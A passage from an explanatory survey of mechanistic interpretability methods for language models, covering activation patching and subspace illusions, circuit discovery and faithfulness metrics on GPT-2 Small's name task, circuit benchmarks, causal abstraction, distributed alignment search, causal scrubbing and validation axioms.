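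Let input A be 5 and input B be 1, and let $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, halfway between the first two hidden values. The patch changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, even though $h_3$ is unchanged. This happens because the patch copies part of the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, into $h_2$, which is normally 0.

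They report the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The model needs to represent which name came first. They used an optimiser to search one MLP's neurons for a direction that carries this information, then patched along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

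| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights discard | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream after that layer | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is real. They also found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that such directions should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

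### The reply to the subspace illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions. They mainly object that the test for an illusion also rules out good explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the $h_3$ direction carries the signal, and patching it from 5 into 1 gives 5. But changes in $h_2$ and $h_3$ that cancel out don't affect the output, and part of the $h_3$ direction consists of such a change. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains gives an output of only 1.8, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

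Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it could have learned only to "return the other answer". Wu and colleagues think a well-supported example would be an interesting discovery about the network's hidden causal structure.

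Makelov and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Several components often share a signal, so one that moves the logits halfway could matter even if it rarely changes the answer. They tested the name directions on new names and sentence templates. They also acknowledged that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other, and that patching one direction would then separate them, but they thought this was unlikely to be common.

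The two teams' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues' own directions changed the preferred name in about 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Their calculation shows that a direction can lose most of its effect in the test and still be genuine. But there is other evidence against the MLP direction. Patching the whole MLP didn't reverse the preference at all, and random weights worked too, so this MLP probably doesn't normally pass information about which name came first to later layers. Makelov and colleagues' practical advice still holds despite the dispute. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where all the information at a position has to pass, and confirming which components write to the direction and which read from it.

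### Keeping interventions realistic

It is hard to tell whether such pathways often mislead researchers, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a real model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

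Rejecting patched activations that lie far from normal ones is an unreliable way to exclude successes that rely on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at spotting these successes. Their activations tended to be closer to normal than those of genuine successes, perhaps because a small push is enough to trigger a pathway. Patching optimised directions was especially likely to succeed through a planted pathway. On this task, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search came mostly through these pathways when they pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges or used new neurons.

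After a patch, Liu and Chen's test forces each later neuron back into its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. If most of it does, the patch was relying on unusual activity. The test was given pairs of successful patches, one that worked through a planted pathway and one that was genuine. When the pathway showed up in individual neurons, the test ranked the planted one as more suspicious 82–100% of the time. It was much less reliable when the pathway used 128 neurons that were each within their normal range and unusual only in combination.

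In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches of the usual kinds. This suggests that these patches rarely work by driving single neurons out of range, since the same threshold caught 80–94% of the planted pathways that did. It caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations, so the low rate provides little evidence about those. In one exception, Liu and Chen searched Qwen2.5-7B for directions that control subject–verb agreement after excluding the most obvious ones, and the test flagged 49 of the 154 successes. These may be natural examples of the problem, but nobody can confirm that without a planted pathway to switch off.

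Experimenters can also penalise unrealistic activity while searching for a direction. Grant and colleagues penalised patched activations that differ from natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the differences without making the patches less accurate. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen's approach looks more promising, because they found that an activation can look normal where the experimenter inserts it and still trigger the wrong pathway. But they have tried it only on GPT-2, and it helped much less when they barred the search from using the genuine signal.

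### What to report

"Head A has 75% recovery" is too little information to interpret. A logit difference that rises from −0.1 to 0.05, against a clean value of 0.1, also gives 75%, though the model barely prefers either verb in any of the three runs. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating and the kind of intervention that defines it. For the patch in the worked example, a usable report might read:

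We chose head A as the best of 144 heads on one set of 500 prompt pairs, then tested it on 500 new pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. We copied head A's output at the last position from the clean run into the corrupted run and recomputed the later layers. This raised the mean logit difference between "has" and "have" from −1.0 to 2.0, compared with 3.0 on the clean run.

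This shows that the experiment tested sufficiency and that nobody has yet tested necessity. The separate set of prompts guards against the possibility that the head ranked first out of 144 partly by luck. The researchers should also report the spread across prompt pairs, since an average recovery of 75% could come from full recovery on three-quarters of the pairs and none on the rest. For steering, they would need to add the strength $\alpha$ and how they chose it. If they used a learned direction, they would need to give its training data and the result of patching the whole component.

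## Assembling a circuit and scoring it

A high recovery score for one head shows that the head matters on certain prompts. To explain a behaviour, researchers must also work out what each head does and how the heads depend on one another, then measure how much of the behaviour the whole circuit accounts for. In one of the most studied cases, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

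Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt names the recipient once and the giver twice. Across 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the recipient's name to the giver's 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names, drop any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule.

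### From the answer back to the names

They started at the logits and worked backwards. At each stage they used path patching to find heads that directly affect the parts they had already found. The replacement activations came from prompts with three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", where no name repeats. This gave them seven groups of heads:

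| Group | Step on the example prompt | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" | They attend mainly to the preceding token, even in random text |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", find that record and so locate the first "John" | In repeated random sequences, they attend to the token after the earlier occurrence |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend directly to the first | They do the same with repeated random tokens |
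| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the last token, read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" | Patching them makes the name movers attend more to the first "John" |
| Name movers | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it | They copy names in general |
| Negative name movers | At the last token, lower the logits of the names they attend to | Their output matches the reverse of copying |
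| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working | Their effect appears after the name movers are gone |

The evidence for copying comes from the weights. The team took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

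The S-inhibition heads change where the name movers look. An attention score compares a vector from the reading position, called the query, with a vector from each earlier position, called the key. The S-inhibition heads write into the query at the last token. They pass on both the name to avoid ("John") and the position of its first appearance (the fourth word), but the position matters more, which would be hard to guess from the simple rule. When the team patched the duplicate-token and induction heads to carry a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

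When the team disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. The team added eight of these, those with the largest effect, to the circuit.

Parts of the account are incomplete. The team left all the MLPs running and didn't explain them, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer. The team also didn't work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

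### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, 3.56. To score a circuit $C$, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference after this replacement. They then defined three criteria.

**Faithfulness** requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. For the 26-head circuit, the difference is 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

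**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that whole mechanism, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly.

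**Minimality** requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head $v$ there should be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|.$$

Every head passed this test with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a low bar.

The circuit did worse on completeness. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps. But when the team built $K$ one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The heads in these sets came from several groups and had no obvious common role. The circuit therefore leaves out some part of how the model does the task.

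A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads revealed the omission, because the model's backup heads took over and the simpler circuit had none.

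The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model identifies the giver by detecting a repeated name, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence about Mary's day before John hands anything over, so that both names appeared twice, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these passages without the circuit.

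### Searching for circuits automatically

This analysis took a great deal of manual patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that step with an algorithm called ACDC. It works on edges, where an edge is the connection through which one component reads another's output. A person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

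1. Start with every edge in the model, and begin at the output.
2. Take one edge into the current component and replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence rises by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, keep it.
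5. Repeat for the other edges, moving back through the model to the input.

One test case for ACDC was GPT-2 Small's completion of "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

ACDC can miss redundant parts. If either of two heads is enough for the task, removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. The second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and which head it contains depends on the order of the search. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. On the Mary and John task, it found the negative name movers only with very small thresholds.

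Testing edges one by one is slow. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which applies the slope-based estimate from attribution patching to every edge, using slopes from the clean run. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the $k$ edges with the largest estimated effects, positive or negative. KL divergence can't serve as the output measure because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every slope is zero. The method may also drop two heads when either is enough on its own, because both slopes can be close to zero.

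On two of three tasks, this method matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did. But its estimates of patching effects were poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Syed and colleagues recommend using the method to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. A later variant, EAP-IG, improves the estimates by averaging slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean values.

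### Benchmarks with known circuits

Human-found circuits make an unreliable answer key, because the people who found them may have missed some edges and included others unnecessarily. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. Each part of the intended algorithm corresponds to particular heads or MLPs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network unless two things held:

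- Swapping a part inside the circuit changes the output just as the algorithm predicts.
- Swapping a part outside the circuit changes nothing.

Without the second penalty, networks learned to give the right answers partly through components that were supposed to be idle.

On 16 of these networks, ACDC found the true edges more reliably than plain edge attribution or subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to select what to keep. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable. Plain attribution may have done worse because the training left very small slopes. These networks are tiny and each performs one task, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on a language model. Gupta and colleagues consider failure more informative because a method that can't find a circuit here is unlikely to find one in a large model.

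Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on real language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores behaviour. If $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, then

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. Such a circuit favours one answer much more strongly than the model does, so it describes the model poorly.

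Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate two scores across circuits of many sizes. CPR averages $f$, so including parts that help with the task raises it. CMD averages $|1-f|$, the distance from the model, so lower is better. If two equally weighted circuits have $f=0.5$ and $f=1.5$, CPR is 1.0, as it would be if both matched the model, but CMD is 0.5.

EAP-IG did best on average. Its main version had CMD scores between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Patching every edge exactly, which should be more accurate, gave the best result for GPT-2 Small on the name task (0.02) but a bad one for the small model Qwen-2.5 (0.49). One reason may be that it was so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

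The benchmark also includes one network with a known circuit for the name task. It scores each method on this network by the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a false one. The main version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, slightly below plain attribution at 0.73, while another version scored 0.81. This is only one network, but it suggests that the method that best reproduces behaviour may not be the best at identifying the circuit's edges.

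*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods raised the best CPR among attribution methods for GPT-2 Small on the name task from 1.85 to 2.43. That is progress if the aim is to find parts that help with the task. But it means the circuits' preference for the right name was, on average, well over twice the model's.

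### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the Mary and John circuit with small changes to the method. The original score was 87%.

Wang and colleagues described connections between heads but removed whole heads when they scored the circuit. Cutting only the connections outside the circuit raised the score substantially. The median score was well over 100% when the test used the token positions that the circuit specifies, and lower when it ignored them. Replacing activations with values from single prompts instead of averages also lowered the score, and the number of prompts used to calculate the averages affected it too.

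The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5/2.05, or 73%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average 525%. The original 87% came from averaging first, which hides how much prompts vary. Miller and colleagues found a spread of up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

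Some of these differences arise because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit if researchers replace its value with zero, which destroys the information, but not if they replace it with the value from another input, which changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had run searches that used values from other inputs but scored them against the circuit defined by replacement with zero, so the searches seemed to fail. When scored against the circuit defined by the same kind of replacement they used, all three search methods recovered it perfectly.

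Under zero ablation, a circuit for the name task must include everything GPT-2 needs, including whatever makes it predict a name next. If ablated activations are instead replaced with averages over prompts with the same structure, the circuit only has to include what GPT-2 uses to choose between names. Both tests are valid, but a score of 87% on one isn't evidence about what the other measures.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

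If a search produces several circuits, researchers usually keep the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this picks the circuit that best reproduces the model's answers. They compared circuits of equal size using two measures:

- $F$ is faithfulness on 100 prompts, measured by how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's (the negative KL divergence).
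- $Q$ is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. On the war-dates task, it is how often the circuit gives a valid year.

A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher $F$ and the other has the higher $Q$. To calculate $Q$, the team always replaced the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts, but they tried other replacements when calculating $F$.

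The team ran ACDC, plain edge attribution, EAP-IG and a mask-training method 30 times each on four tasks for which people had already found circuits. Even when both measures used the same kind of replacement, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The problem also appeared when the team made rival circuits by swapping some edges of a known circuit for others, so it doesn't come only from the search methods.

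The two measures can disagree simply because they measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, but it gives the wrong answer. One that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.49 and gives the right answer. The average difference in $Q$ among misranked pairs was also small, between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. With three sets of replacement values for each of 100 prompts, one point is only about three answers, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. The larger differences are harder to dismiss. When the team calculated $F$ with zero ablation on edited circuits for the war-dates task, $F$ misranked 53% of pairs, with an average difference in $Q$ of 26 points.

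Geng and colleagues attribute misleading circuit scores to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still take input from the parts outside it, so replacing the outside signals changes those inputs. A circuit may therefore score well because it tolerates the replacements, not because it is closer to what the model does.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and whose $Q$ differed by at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model and recalculated $F$. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals on one set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the other. In 96 of the 100 cases, some selection corrected the ranking, so that the circuit with the higher $Q$ ranked higher on faithfulness. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups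 of signals was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It doesn't show that context distortion causes 96% of misrankings, because the team chose the cases and searched for a repair. A search that long might also reverse many correct rankings. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it couldn't compute itself.

A higher $Q$ doesn't mean a circuit is the true one, because two circuits can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. $Q$ also depends on replacing signals from outside the circuit, so it can be distorted in the same way as $F$. Geng and colleagues show that two reasonable measures of the same circuits often disagree, and that the choice of replacement affects how often.

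### Reproducing the model's mistakes

An explanation of how a model chooses names should cover the prompts where it chooses wrongly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a paper from an overlapping team, measured agreement separately on the model's correct answers and its errors. On an error, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-2 Small on the name task, with averages replacing the signals outside the circuit:

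| Circuit | Faithfulness (1 is a perfect match) | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads found by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (trains a mask over edges) | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A circuit can agree with the model on nearly every prompt without reproducing any of its errors. GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a rule that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time.

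When a model makes an error, it often only slightly prefers the wrong answer, so a small disturbance can change its choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, and the gap between how often circuits reproduced each shrank or disappeared in some settings. On hard science questions, for example, one circuit in Llama 3.1 reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, 46.7% of the close correct answers and 54.9% of errors. On the name task, however, a gap remained for every circuit. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. In an experiment with ACDC, giving errors half of the total weight during the search raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

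They had more success by adding parts to the circuit found by hand. They searched for heads that would reproduce errors and added 63, counting a head once for each position where it is active. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the giver's name reproduced 20.4%.

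The additions also showed part of why the model goes wrong. On some prompts, the object being given affects the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the name movers away from the giver. The team replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with the information from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit could hardly have captured this effect, because the averages that replaced its missing heads blend many different objects.

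The larger circuit matches the model better but is harder to understand, and the search used errors to choose its parts. With the extra heads, the circuit reproduced 137 more of GPT-2's errors but no longer reproduced 106 of its correct answers, so overall agreement barely changed. Whether the extra heads are worth including depends on whether the reader wants to know how GPT-2 usually succeeds or why it sometimes fails.

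### What to demand of a circuit score

A reader should first check which parts of the model the researchers replaced when they scored the circuit. In the name task, every MLP kept running, so the 26 heads did not reach 87% on their own. As with a single patch, researchers should describe the intervention exactly. They should also say how they averaged the results and give the score under at least one other reasonable replacement. If the two scores differ widely, the claim holds only for what the first replacement tests.

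Researchers should also compare a circuit's score with baselines, such as random circuits of the same size and a rule that always gives the right answer. Since larger circuits can match a model just by containing most of it, researchers should report scores at several sizes. A score above 100% should count as a mismatch.

Researchers should report an average score with its spread across prompts, and give separate results for the model's correct answers and its errors, along with the number of errors. If they used the score to choose among circuits, they should recalculate it on new prompts. They should also look hard for tests the circuit fails, as the greedy search did, because random removals had made that circuit look complete.

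Meeting all these criteria shows only that a circuit's parts are enough to reproduce the behaviour under the tested conditions. The claim that a head is a "name mover" depends on other evidence, such as the copying test. Two researchers could agree on all 26 heads and their score and still disagree about the algorithm those heads carry out.

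## Testing an account of the algorithm against its rivals

A network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ might add $x$ and $y$ first, or $y$ and $z$ first. Both algorithms give the right sum on every input and could run on the same components, so test scores and circuit scores would not distinguish them. They differ only in their intermediate steps, so a researcher can change an intermediate value inside the network and check which algorithm would give the resulting output.

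### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains its method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose a researcher thinks that the activations at some location $L$ hold $S=x+y$, and that later layers add $z$. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (2, 3, 4), and a source input, (5, 1, 8), then repeats the base run with the source run's activations at $L$. This is activation patching, which the paper calls an interchange intervention, but here the proposed algorithm predicts the exact output. The source has $S=6$ and the base has $z=4$, so the output should be 10.

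If $L$ instead holds $y+z$, as the rival algorithm might have it, the swap brings in 9 and the answer should be 2 + 9 = 11. Other answers would point to other contents:

| What $L$ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 10 |
| $y+z$ | 11 |
| $x$ alone | 12 |
| $z$ alone | 13 |
| The whole sum | 14 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 9 |

One pair of inputs isn't enough, because the two rivals predict the same output on 6.7% of random pairs. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after matching swaps:

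$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\!\left[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ with the activations at $L$ taken from source $s$, and $A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap of $S$. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs. A low IIA at one location doesn't refute the algorithm, since the network may store $S$ elsewhere.

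An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always have matching results. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues use a stricter version, constructive abstraction, which also requires each variable to have its own group of neurons.

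The method can fail to find a match between a network and a proposed algorithm. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on judging whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain words such as "every", "no" and "not". A BERT-based network got 88% right, and its internals partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the correct answers. A simpler network got 46% right, and its internals showed no match.

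### Searching for variables that neurons share

Swapping whole neurons works only if each variable has neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a tiny network in which this fails. Its two inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it reports whether both are true:

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,\qquad \text{“true” if } h_1+h_2>1.8.$$

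The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines the two. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, swapping the first variable should give "true". But copying $h_1$ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

The algorithm is still correct. The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

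Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable rotation from examples:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy.
2. Build a training set of base and source inputs, each pair labelled with the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. Rotate the activations from both runs with a matrix $R$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
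4. Adjust $R$ to make the network's outputs match the labels. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure IIA on pairs not used in training.

Geiger and colleagues tried rival algorithms on a network that compares two pairs of objects. It should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. Guessing scores 50%. These are the best of three searches in the first layer, with 16 neurons and $k=8$:

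| What the algorithm computes first | IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% |
| Nothing: it stores the first object | 52% |

Without rotation, an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached only 60% for the best algorithm. The 90% isn't evidence against that algorithm, because a network that checks both pairs also checks the left one. But these figures come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

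Even a perfect IIA can fail to rule out a rival account. Suppose that $L$ in the adding network stores $x$ and $y$ separately, and a later layer adds all three digits. Swapping $L$ would still give 10, although the network never computes $x+y$ as a separate step. Geiger and colleagues found such a case in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a representation of whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. A second search then split this representation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the layer was storing the words and a later part of the network had to work out the relation. The same check on the network that compares pairs did no better than chance, which is good evidence that this network does compute whether the objects match.

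*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later applied DAS to a larger model, Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In this version, the search also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Researchers still use DAS, for example in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and looks for the predicted change in the output. Causal scrubbing keeps the variable the same, changes everything that the hypothesis says is irrelevant, and checks that the output stays put. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For the adding network, it would go like this:

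1. State the hypothesis in full: $L$ holds only $x+y$, another location $M$ holds only $z$, the output adds the two, and no other part matters.
2. For the input (2, 3, 4), take the activations at $L$ from a random input whose first two digits add up to 5, such as (1, 4, 9). Take those at $M$ from a random input that ends in 4, such as (7, 7, 4). Take all others from any inputs at all.
3. Let the network finish and check whether it still answers 9.
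4. Repeat for many inputs and measure how much of the original performance survives.

In a deeper network, the researcher works backwards from the output, replacing each part's inputs in the same way. Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another network checks brackets.

Scrubbing tests the whole hypothesis at once, including the claim that the rest of the network doesn't matter. But it favours weak hypotheses. Someone who claims only that every activation depends on the entire input can replace each activation only with itself, so the output can't change and the hypothesis passes. A good score therefore means little unless the hypothesis allowed the activations to vary a lot. Scrubbing also can't distinguish a location that stores $x+y$ from one that stores $x$ and $y$ side by side, because both give 9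 after these replacements.

### Axioms for a valid interpretation

Interchange interventions and scrubbing both test an explanation by the network's final output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose also checking the intermediate steps directly. They borrow the idea from program analysis, where engineers replace a program with a simpler approximation they can reason about.

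The researcher splits the network and the interpretation into the same number of steps and supplies two kinds of translation. An abstraction map $\alpha$ turns activations into the interpretation's symbols, for example a vector into "$x+y=5$". A concretisation map $\gamma$ turns symbols back into activations. The interpretation must then satisfy four axioms on a stated distribution of inputs, each with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

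| Axiom | Check on the adding network |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After running the network up to step $i$, the translated activations match what the interpretation has computed from the input |
| Component equivalence | Given the network's own state before step $i$, the interpretation's version of that step gives the right symbols |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing everything up to step $i$ with the interpretation leaves the output unchanged |
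| Component replaceability | Replacing only step $i$ leaves the output unchanged |

Checking each step on its own isn't enough, because errors can build up. If ten steps are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent and never cancel, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time. The tests take little work. The researcher counts violations on a test set and calculates a confidence interval for $\epsilon$. If none of 1,000 inputs violates an axiom, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.4%.

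Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula joins clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network got 99.76% of test formulas right.

The team worked out from attention patterns that the first of the model's two layers turns the string of symbols into a list of clauses. The second layer tries different assignments of values, of which there are at most 32. Attention patterns didn't explain this layer, so the team fitted decision trees to describe what it computes. The team reports that the full interpretation satisfies the axioms, and that an earlier account of a network that does modular addition does too, although the earlier researchers had not provided the evidence that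 the two prefix axioms require.

The 2-SAT account is unusually complete because it covers every step from input to output. The decision trees are better evidence of what the second layer's neurons respond to than of how they compute their responses. Palumbo and colleagues consider their four axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and two different interpretations could satisfy all of them.

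### How many explanations can pass

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They then applied the field's own tests in both of the usual orders.

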